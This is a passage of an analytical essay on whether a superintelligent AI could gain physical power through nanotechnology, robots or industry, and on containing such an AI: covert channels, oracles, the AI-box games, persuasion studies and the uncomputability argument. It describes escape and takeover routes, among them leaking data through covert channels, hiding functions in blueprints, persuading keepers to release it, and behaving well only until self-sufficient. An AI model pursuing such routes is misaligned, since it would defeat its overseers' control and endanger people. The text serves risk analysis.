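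Reliability is a further obstacle, because mistakes can do more harm in a laboratory than on a screen. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or put somebody in danger. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots make and test new materials through the night. When a rack jams or a sample spills, they can't always reset themselves, so the system wakes a graduate student, who looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed the evidence up to August 2026 and concluded that such laboratories work within limits, but that nobody has yet shown they can run reliably without supervision.

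### General-purpose robots

Many of the jobs people still do in automated laboratories are simple, such as loading plates, wiping up spills and freeing a stuck rack. A robot that could do them would be valuable to an AI without a body. It could not position atoms directly, because a robot's fingertip is tens of millions of times as wide as an atom, so it would have to operate the specialised instruments that people use now.

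Yudkowsky and Soares believe that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a sufficiently capable AI could make good use of the robots that already exist. They add that the longer AI takes to become that capable, the more robots there will be. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an experiment from August 2025 that gives some support to the point about software. Two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to get a robot dog to perform a series of tasks. The team with access to Claude did more, and did it faster, than the team with only the internet. The robot was an ordinary commercial model, so the improvement came from better use of the same hardware.

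Connecting AI to machines is also getting easier. Zhu and Cai report that in August 2026 Anthropic previewed a common standard that would let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device. But much of the world's equipment isn't programmable. Petersson joked that nobody at Andon Labs had found a software interface for a coffee maker, and the café needs baristas. Agents can also misjudge what they see. At a public event in 2026, three agents each confidently misidentified a coat hanger, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*.

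A superintelligence could presumably recognise everyday objects such as a coat hanger, but it would still have to cope with a robot's worn joints and imprecise sensors, and with objects that slip. It would also need robots in the right building, and a laboratory's owner is likely to notice a robot installed without permission.

### Small orders and large factories

Critics of the nanotechnology scenario have pointed out that a customer can get only a tiny quantity of protein by post in a few days. To compete with governments and armies, an AI would need to make its product in large quantities, which would require buildings, equipment, power and permits. It would probably also need lawyers before construction could start. All of this is possible, but it takes years even for companies that have staff and money. A self-driving laboratory is also expensive. The system that the US Department of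 Energy opened at PNNL in December 2025 cost $47 million.

The usual reply is that the starting quantity hardly matters if the product can replicate itself. A millionth of a gram would reach a tonne after about 40 doublings. That would take less than two days at one doubling an hour, the rate Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from Drexler, and less than six weeks at one a day. A sample that small can also contain many molecules, about ten trillion in the case of an average protein.

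The arithmetic is right, but it applies only once the AI has a machine that can copy itself outside a laboratory and obtain enough energy and raw material. Until then, the AI depends on other people's equipment for everything it makes, and it may need a great deal of specialised equipment to make a product too small to see. The objection about scale is therefore weak against the last stage of the scenario but quite strong against the earlier ones.

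### The pace of the work

Yudkowsky imagined the whole process taking about a week. The protein project took six months to complete six rounds, and it was improving a process scientists had used for years. Each reaction needed about 20 hours, so the reactions for all six rounds would have taken five days if all the plates in each round could have run at once. Much of the remaining time presumably went on preparing materials, waiting for machines and sorting out problems.

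These figures could also improve a lot, because the chemistry took so little of the time. Automated laboratories are already much faster than people at some kinds of work. The A-Lab runs its cycle of experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and a drug company in Salt Lake City can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. An AI that could use laboratories like these for its own purposes wouldn't be limited to human speed. But each took years to develop and does a narrow range of work, so the AI would have to find one that suited its purpose or wait for people to build it.

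Kokotajlo replied to titotal that people could follow the AIs' instructions without understanding them. In effect, people would serve as the AIs' hands. This would save a good deal of time, since researchers spend much of theirs reading, planning, arguing and waiting for one another. But it wouldn't make the physical work any faster, and it assumes that people can do that work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, many people with detailed advice on demand still couldn't. The reply is much stronger for an AI with trained technicians, and Kokotajlo's obedient nation would include a great many of them.

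Treating people as actuators also wastes their judgment. The AI Village event went ahead partly because its host understood the goal and improvised when the plan fell short. Laboratory staff did much the same when they noticed that GPT-5's results were too erratic and fixed the solutions. A person who only follows instructions would have carried on producing bad data. A superintelligence might give instructions that never needed fixing, but it would have to know in advance about every sticky pipette and mislabelled bottle.

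### Helpers as witnesses

Every person who helps is also a person who might tell somebody. Suppose that each helper independently has a small chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it:

| Number of helpers | At least one report, if each has a 0.1% chance | At least one report, if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |

So a plan that needs a couple of assistants might well go unnoticed, but one that needs several hundred people probably wouldn't, unless each of them had very little to notice. How likely each person is to report the project depends a great deal on their work. Someone who packs an ordinary order has almost nothing to report, while a specialist who spends months on an unfamiliar machine will wonder what it is for. The jobs that most need skilled people are therefore also the most likely to give the project away.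 Even then, a report stops the project only if somebody believes it and acts on it.

Automation reduces the number of people who would witness an AI's work in a laboratory. The Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley runs a $1 million automated system for studying microbes from cattle with one automation engineer and one microbiologist. If an AI could do the same work with a laboratory like that, two people might be enough, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. But those two would know the laboratory very well, and staff would come in every morning to see what had happened overnight. They could also check the records kept by the equipment. *La Agente Óptima* and *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* both describe systems designed to let people check afterwards what the agent had done.

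## Whether an AI would need nanotechnology to do physical harm

The difficulty of running a secret laboratory project would matter much less if an AI could get what it wanted without one, as Yudkowsky and Soares think it could. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, they write that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology let it "win immediately". The takeover story in their book therefore doesn't involve nanotechnology. They still expect a real superintelligence to develop something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, but they treat this as an additional advantage.

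*Stuxnet, not Skynet* is more critical of the example. It argues that answering sceptics with "magical" technologies is probably a mistake, because fairly ordinary technology would be enough for an AI much better at strategy than people. The Spanish conquered the Aztecs with a few large advantages, none of them magical. A commenter on the post distinguishes forecasting from exploratory engineering, which works out what might be possible under assumptions that almost nobody expects to hold. If the nanotechnology scenario is exploratory engineering, finding a flaw in it rules out only one of an AI's options.

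That is a reasonable defence, but the conclusion depends on the example. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario needs only about a week and a few helpers. An AI that relied on factories and robots would need far more time and people. Anyone who drops nanotechnology from the argument therefore also has to drop the one-week timescale, unless they can name another route that is just as fast.

### Harm, extinction and upkeep

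Part of the confusion comes from treating three outcomes as one. An AI might do serious harm, cause human extinction, or replace the human labour that keeps its chips and power running. Serious harm is the easiest, because an AI could do it even if it were switched off afterwards. Extinction is much harder, because people live almost everywhere. Replacing human labour need not hurt anybody, and many companies are trying to do it for profit. But an AI could not keep pursuing its goals without people unless it replaced their labour.

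Nanotechnology features in the argument mainly because it would replace human labour quickly. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* accepts that there are probably much easier ways to kill everyone, but says that most of them would leave the AI with nobody to make its chips or supply its power. Machines that copied themselves using sunlight and air would solve that problem, since they could build whatever the AI needed. Yudkowsky's emphasis in *AGI Ruin* on doing without human infrastructure fits this reading.

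Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, calls this condition self-sufficiency. In a January 2026 post she defined a self-sufficient population of AIs as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. With hardware like today's, robots would have to maintain power stations and data centres, mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips, and build and repair one another. If people had still been doing the physical work at power stations, even AIs that knew how to run them might not be able to build robots before the electricity failed.

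Cotra concludes that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. An AI that understands its situation and wants to keep going therefore has a strong reason to wait, but one that miscalculates, or whose goal doesn't require it to survive, might kill everyone anyway. Depending on people also wouldn't stop an AI from taking control and making them keep working. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could firmly control the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks, and the one-shot post also says that an AI could take over human institutions without nanobots.

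### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, is the most detailed public attempt to examine extinction separately. It came from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They took three dangers that people commonly regard as existential and asked whether an AI could use each of them to kill everyone. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, and they did not ask whether an AI would want to try.

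They judged that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, though not impossible, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. The AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

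The team reached a different conclusion about each of the three dangers, according to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with one of them and could not rule it out for another. They considered the third a true extinction threat, but found it unclear what an AI would contribute.

The fourth requirement is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency, but RAND gives a different reason for it. Cotra argues that an AI that still depended on people would not outlive them for long, whereas RAND argues that it might fail before it had killed everyone. In one of the scenarios, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, while some communities were still alive. An AI would therefore need to replace human labour before it could cause human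 extinction.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to three methods that people had already thought of. It also thought RAND should have considered what an AI would need to do to gain control, since conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the attack on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its nine million inhabitants, or about one in 8,000. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

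The second objection is a good one. RAND's study counts only complete extinction, so its result doesn't show how hard it would be for an AI to take control. But the Dutch surrendered to a country with an army that could occupy theirs. A bodiless AI has no soldiers, so it would need people or robots to enforce its orders. The Observatory suggests that it could hire people with stolen money or manipulate their beliefs, which again raises the question of how many would cooperate and for how long.

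RAND's first requirement, that extinction by any of its three methods is plausible only if somebody intends it, is also open to dispute. According to *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, humans have brought chimpanzees close to extinction mostly without trying to, killing 80% of them in about a century through habitat destruction, poaching and disease, even though killing them is illegal. An indifferent AI might do something similar to humans by covering farmland with data centres. But it could do this to all of humanity only if it no longer needed any of us, so even unintended extinction depends on replacing human labour.

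Present systems are well short of RAND's requirements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This list does not include nanotechnology. The Safety Report came out before the strongest models of late 2026, so it may already be a little out of date.

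### Robots and factories

Robots are the obvious alternative to nanotechnology if an AI is to replace human labour. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe an industrial expansion in which AI first directs human workers, then automated industry reproduces itself without them, and atomically precise manufacturing comes last. In Yudkowsky's scenario, nanotechnology comes first, and the AI uses it to build its industry.

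In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described how the early phases might go. Cars and robots have similar components, so a country could convert its car factories to make robots, as countries converted civilian factories in wartime. Superintelligences in a data centre would then control the robots. Until there were enough robots, the AIs could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Coaching did little for novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, but much factory work is easier to learn than biology.

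*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Binder used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there would be nobody to staff them. If factories could make their own workers, far more of their output could go into expansion. Binder found that the economy's physical output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. He assumed no new technology beyond AI that could do any cognitive job as well as a person, at a competitive cost.

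Getting there from today's economy would be slower. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years because the incentive would be strong. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

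Drexler's hypothetical factory would double 24 times in a day, while Binder's economy would need about 24 years to double that many times. But Binder's economy would begin with existing industry rather than one tiny machine, so it would need far fewer doublings to become formidable. His figures also describe countries and companies investing openly on a huge scale, so they are of little use for estimating how fast a single AI could build an industry in secret.

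The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects all this to take much longer. He debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) and cited a company whose delivery robots already worked well six years earlier. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth buying, however well it moves. Lee also doubts that AIs would have all the practical knowledge they needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replied that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

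Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening.

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and keep people for the rest, because a cheap specialised robot with a human helper will often beat a humanoid one. Binder argues that this need not prevent rapid growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But that economy would still stop if the people left, so Binder could be right about growth even if Lee is right that AI would still depend on people.

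Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. To keep that many people working, an AI would have to preserve much of ordinary society. If it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, she points out, a small group that it had coerced or won over might be enough.

Even an AI that could barely survive without people might prefer to keep them. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes the point at which machines could produce anything in an industry without people from the point at which they would produce more without people than with them. Chess programs have passed the second point, since a human partner now makes them play worse. An AI between the two points would lose a lot of output if it got rid of people, but it might accept the loss if it thought people were about to shut it down.

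The industrial route has one large advantage over a secret nanotechnology project because people want to build the robots anyway. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* considers automating the economy the hard part of replacing humanity, and a commenter remarks that humans will happily cooperate with that part. The AI would have to hide only its intentions, and hundreds of workers in a robot factory would have nothing unusual to report. Another paper from RAND warns that a single software update could make millions of robots in ordinary use serve a hostile AI.

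Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of this route in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In SuperSummary's account of the plot, a catastrophe leaves the world so short of workers that resistance to automation disappears, and factories start making humanoid robots. So their story still requires a replacement for human labour, but uses robots instead of nanotechnology. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that the AIs would not need to be superintelligent, because even AIs about as capable as people could come to outnumber us and control more resources.

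### What depends on feasibility

The feasibility of nanotechnology therefore affects how much time people would have to prevent an AI from defeating humanity more than it affects whether an AI could ever do so. The one-shot post argues that an AI that can't yet replace people has good reason to do useful, safe work for them, whatever its ultimate goals. Researchers could use the years before an AI can replace people to study systems more capable than themselves, and to correct them or shut them down. If an AI could build nanobots within a week of reaching the internet, people might have no chance to recover from their first serious mistake.

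A slow route would also leave more evidence. Cotra wants researchers to map everything that goes into making and powering AI, and to track how many people it still requires. The number of robots in chip factories and the share of work they do would be hard to conceal. An AI's intentions would be much harder to observe, since one that behaved well only because it needed people would look the same as one that meant them no harm. Years of good behaviour might persuade its owners to automate the remaining jobs.

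An AI that starts slowly could still move quickly later. The one-shot post predicted that its argument would weaken over several decades as factories and robots improved, because an AI could then run its own experiments. Cotra considers nanobots a separate path to self-sufficiency and finds it hard to justify giving that path a very low probability.

The feasibility of nanotechnology also affects what people might ask an AI to do. Some researchers, including Yudkowsky, have discussed a "pivotal act", a drastic step that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. A standard example is building nanobots that destroy the world's AI chips. The one-shot post calls this a terrible first job for an AI that nobody fully trusts. If nanobots took years of laboratory work, developers determined to have them might carry out every physical task the AI requested, which would let it act in the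 physical world without a body.

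## What containment is and why a useful AI is hard to contain

If developers asked an untrusted AI to design nanobots, they would presumably try to contain it while it worked. They would have to decide which channels it may use and what may pass through each. The AI is contained as long as it affects the world outside its computer only through those channels and within those limits. Whether a system is contained therefore depends on the limits its developers want to enforce. For example, a chatbot that can write to its users but can't open a web page is contained if the aim is to keep it off the web, but not if the aim is to stop it from influencing strangers.

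Containment limits what an AI can do, which is different from shaping what it wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction, which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues summarise in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Boxing an AI and running it on inferior hardware are two ways to limit it. A box is supposed to work however bad the AI's aims are, and it would be unnecessary if they were perfectly good. Containment can also give people time to find out what the aims are. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers proposed keeping advanced AI inside simulated worlds until people fully understood how it tended to behave.

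Switching an AI off is also different from containing it. It stops the AI from doing anything more, but it doesn't recall a message the AI has already sent or dismantle a machine somebody has built to the AI's design. Somebody, or an automatic trigger, also has to detect the problem in time, whereas containment is supposed to protect people before anyone has noticed a problem.

### The confinement problem

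Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered an early version of this problem, in which a customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data. A modern example would be a tax program that needs a person's income, which the program's owner has no right to see. Even if the customer stops the program from sending messages to its owner, it may still leak the data. If the owner charges for the service, the program can hide a little information in the amount of the bill. It can also vary how hard the computer works, and another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed.

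Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other records that the program can write and somebody else can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, have a proper purpose, but the program can abuse them. Covert channels, such as changes in the computer's speed, are "not intended for information transfer at all".

Lampson knew that a program would not leak information if it kept no memory between uses and never called any other program. But he considered this rule "quite impractical", because even reading a file involves the operating system. The alternative was to list every channel the operating system provides and block each one. He thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and that there was probably no rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

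According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones would slow the system unreasonably. Lampson had already suggested the less demanding option of tolerating some leakage and limiting its rate. Whether that is enough depends on the length of the message. At one bit a second, the 432 bits that specify a protein of 100 units would leak in just over seven minutes.

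The program in Lampson's example has an owner outside who expects a message and knows how to read it. A contained AI may have no such recipient. Making its computer speed up and slow down, or changing physical side effects such as heat and radio emissions, would achieve nothing unless somebody or something outside was paying attention. An AI whose keepers read its answers has a much more obvious channel.

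### Answers that people use

An AI is useful only if somebody uses its answers, and it then affects the world through that person. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Chalmers's conclusion that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". People might also want to withhold facts about the real world from an AI so that it couldn't work out how to manipulate its keepers, but as Fox notes, an AI that knew nothing about the real world couldn't help with any real problem.

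Bostrom described the same dilemma. Alfonseca and colleagues report his view that completely isolating an AI might mean giving up its enormous potential benefits, while even minimal communication with it can't guarantee safety. Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg had earlier studied oracles, AIs that only answer questions, as a compromise. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested restricting the AI further, to yes-or-no answers.

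A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which leaves little room for a persuasive speech or an explanation. Twenty such answers could pick out the best of a million drugs that the keepers had already listed, but the keepers wouldn't learn why it was the best. Keepers who wanted more could keep asking, and 432 answers could give them a complete protein sequence that the AI had chosen. The restriction slows down the useful work as much as it slows down the AI's influence.

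The trade-off is more severe for some kinds of work than for others. If an AI supplies a mathematical proof, its keepers can check it with a program such as Lean and learn that the theorem is true without trusting the AI, but nobody can check the design of a new machine as completely before building it.

A design for a machine is therefore the clearest example of the problem. Suppose the keepers ask for a better tool for building molecules, and the AI gives them a blueprint for one that also does something they didn't ask for. If they build it, the AI will have acted on the physical world without leaving its box or persuading anyone to release it.

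In some ways this is easier for the AI than Yudkowsky's original scenario, where it has to find helpers on the internet and hide what they are working on. The keepers already have staff and money, and they want the project to succeed. They would run experiments and tell the AI the results, so it wouldn't need a design that worked the first time. But they would know where the design came from, and could examine every part or decide not to build it. This protects them only if they can recognise a hidden function in something they couldn't have designed themselves. They could refuse to build anything they didn't fully understand, but then they might have to turn down the most valuable designs.

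### The AI-box experiment

A contained AI might also ask its keepers to let it out. The people Yudkowsky was arguing with in 2002 thought sealed hardware would be enough to contain an AI, because they couldn't imagine anything it could say that would make them let it out, so he offered to play the AI.

The game takes place over text chat. One player is the AI and the other is its gatekeeper, who has sole authority to release it. Yudkowsky wrote out full rules after the second game:

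- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for an agreed time, usually at least two hours, but may resist by any means, including flatly refusing or dropping out of character.
- The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game.
- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. A trick doesn't count.
- The AI player decides the result of any test in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can say "here it is", and the cure works.
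- Afterwards, the players reveal only who won, unless both agree to say more.

Under the rules, the AI also does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a "nanomanufacturing device". Yudkowsky recognised that a real AI could obviously escape this way, but he wanted to test whether an AI could change a person's mind. The game therefore leaves out what may be the easier way to escape.

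Yudkowsky won the first two games, in March and July 2002. He had promised to pay the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if they held out. Other people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three of them, won the first game, lost the next two, and stopped because he didn't like how he behaved when he started to lose. He has never published the transcripts, and has said about his method only that there was no clever trick and he did it "the hard way".

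Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 more games. *AI boxing*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, records that Corwin set no time limit and approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached Yudkowsky. The entry gives no exact score, saying only that the two men won on "many - but not all" occasions. A forum commenter, relying on what they called "extremely fallible memory", described what seem to be Corwin's games. In this account, everyone released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian who considered AI research immoral and refused to discuss it beyond a certain point.

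Later players have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. Tuxedage lost other games before and after these, and thought that gatekeepers should win by default. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who lost, disagreed with the decision to let the AI out after thinking about it for a while, and compared it to a "phase". A real AI might be able to escape during such a phase.

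### What the games can show

The games are good evidence against the claim that nobody who had firmly decided to keep an AI in its box could be talked out of it, since one honest counterexample refutes that claim and there have been several. They are very poor evidence about how often it would happen, because three wins in five games are statistically compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky won both games with small stakes and only one of the three with large stakes, which might suggest that gatekeepers resist harder when they have more to lose. But if his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, there would still have been a 30% chance that he won both small-stakes games.

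Even those figures generalize only if the gatekeepers were typical, which they almost certainly weren't. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers were interested enough in AI to seek him out. One commenter on Tuxedage's post wondered whether members of the forum lose because they are unusually willing to take arguments seriously. Some AI researchers may be the same, so that explanation isn't entirely reassuring.

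The secrecy prevents anyone else from repeating the experiment. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he thought readers would look at the argument that had worked and say it wouldn't have worked on them. They might well be wrong, since the AI player could have used a different argument on them. When the players of a later game published their log, one reader did comment that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did. But without Yudkowsky's transcripts, nobody can tell whether his arguments would affect a trained keeper or only somebody who enjoyed the philosophical puzzle. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

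The game is also easier for the AI than a real case in some ways and harder in others. The gatekeepers knew that no actual AI was present, so they risked at most some money and a little pride by giving in. They had to keep talking, and they had no colleagues to consult. But a human player has only human powers of persuasion and a few hours, and can't produce a real cure for a gatekeeper's sick relative. A superintelligence might have years and a large record of useful work to point to.

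### Controlled evidence on persuasion

Researchers have since measured how persuasive language models are, with far larger samples and published methods. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The result matters for containment because many people had assumed that conspiracy theorists were almost impossible to persuade.

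In a 2025 study, Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human opponents in short online debates with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had a few facts about the other person, such as their age and politics, it was more persuasive than the human opponents in 64% of the debates where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human.

In the largest of these studies, also from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. A typical conversation moved their opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive combination of methods moved them by about 16. Personal information made little difference, unlike in Salvi's debates, but training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended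 to make their claims less accurate.

Changing someone's opinion is much easier than getting them to break a rule. A keeper could decide that an AI probably deserved more freedom and still leave it in the box. An experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, also from 2025, comes closer to testing this because it measured what people did. Participants took a quiz for money while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards particular answers. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding, but Claude was more successful, even when arguing for wrong answers that cost participants money. However, the participants hadn't been warned to expect a dangerous AI or trained to resist one.

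The models in these experiments were far weaker than those of late 2026, so their results are best treated as a minimum for what AI can do. An AI that talks to its keepers every day has many chances to persuade them, so it doesn't need a sentence that would make anyone do anything, and none of the experiments suggests that such a sentence exists. If each conversation had an independent 1% chance of leading to the AI's release, the chance of release within 300 conversations would be about 95%. The true figure would be lower if a keeper who had refused once was likely to keep refusing, and it would depend heavily on whether one person could release the AI alone.

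### The argument that containment is uncomputable

Alfonseca and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on human weakness. They claim to show mathematically that no program could contain a superintelligence. They call an AI containable if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this correctly for every program and every input.

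The new proof shows that a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose somebody has written a detector that examines any program and its input, always finishes, and always says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless calculation, for example one that looks for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stops if it finds one.
3. Write a new program that first runs this calculation and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
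4. The new program harms people if and only if the calculation finishes.
5. Give the new program to the detector without running it. Its verdict reveals whether the calculation would finish.

The detector could do this for any calculation, which Turing proved impossible, so no such detector can exist. To apply the result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that something it could do would harm people.

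The proof is correct, but it establishes less than the title suggests. It rules out a method that works for every program, but people may still be able to find out whether a particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can see what it will do. The response compares the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have also proved useful properties of much larger programs, including an operating system.

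One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own illustrations has since shown that a particular case can be solved even when the general problem can't. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 nobody knew which program with five internal states was the busy beaver, because about 40 candidates might or might not run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case and checked the proof by computer.

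The assumption about superintelligence also holds for an ordinary phone, which can run any program that fits in its memory. If the argument made a superintelligence uncontainable, it would do the same for a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use phones every day without proof that they are safe, but doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. CSER adds that developers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Even an AI that could run any program wouldn't necessarily choose programs unpredictably. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also carry out any program, but people generally have reasons for what they do.

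Real computers have limited memory, so a program on one must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, it is therefore always possible to find out which it will do. This doesn't help in practice, because even a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

Fox disputes a related step, in which Alfonseca and colleagues cite Rice's theorem. The theorem extends Turing's result to any non-trivial property of what a program computes, but containment also depends on how the program computes it. Two programs can give identical answers while only one of them briefly writes a secret into memory, where somebody might read it. Fox concludes that whether containment is decidable is still an open question. This objection doesn't affect the proof about the harm detector, which doesn't use Rice's theorem. Fox still suspects that containment is undecidable,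 partly because of the AI-box games. That is a strange reason, since the games concern whether people can be persuaded and have no bearing on what a program can decide.

The proof is more informative when read as another version of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. It rules out a detector that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one, but not a cautious detector that stops every program it can't prove safe. The simplest cautious detector stops everything, which is perfectly safe but useless. A better one would let some harmless programs through, but it would always stop others by mistake. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the other option of accepting a small error rate, which they think could be made arbitrarily small but never zero. How small it would need to be depends on how much damage one mistake could do.

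The practical difficulty is that developers understand large AI models far less well than the programs that engineers have proved safe. CSER accepts that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice even if nothing makes them unpredictable in principle. Most of the software that would make up a box has not been proved safe either, and it sometimes fails, as it did when several OpenAI agents got out of their sandboxes in 2026. Engineers might be able to prove that a program's output goes only to one screen, but they have no comparable way to prove what the AI's keepers will do after reading it.

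## Unintended channels and how plausible the unusual escape routes are

Even a proof that a program's output goes only to one screen would be about an idealised computer, in which every wire carries a 0 or a 1 and affects only the parts its designer joined it to. In a real computer, voltages swing between two levels, and the machine gives off heat, sound and radio waves that vary with what the program is doing. An unintended channel, one that the designers did not plan, may arise from a physical side effect like these or from a statistical pattern in data that looks harmless.

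Designers miss such channels because they work from a simplified picture of the circuit. Thompson (1997) explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that designing a circuit in full physical detail is impractical, because it would take equations for how every piece of metal, oxide and silicon affects the rest. Engineers instead divide a circuit into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts may affect each other, and treat each finished part as one block in a larger design. This works extremely well, but engineers don't check for interactions that their simplified picture leaves out. The covert channels in Lampson's confinement problem are of this type. Researchers have shown repeatedly that computers with no network connection can leak signals.

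### The evolved chip

Thompson, of the University of Sussex, wanted to see what a circuit would look like without the engineers' restrictions. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with cells that software can reconnect at any time, and confined the circuit to a corner of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass on the result. A string of 1,800 bits specified the settings of all 100 cells.

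The chip had to tell two tones apart, settling its output at one voltage for a tone of 1,000 cycles a second and at another for 10,000. This would be easy with a clock to time the cycles, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell on the chip reacts within about five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

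A program searched for a design by trial and error, using a method loosely modelled on natural selection. It started with 50 random strings and loaded each one onto the real chip. It played ten half-second bursts of tone and scored the design by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. To make the next generation, it kept the best string and produced 49 others from the higher-scoring ones, usually by joining parts of two parents, with two or three random changes in each. None of the first 50 could do the task. After two or three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages with no visible delay.

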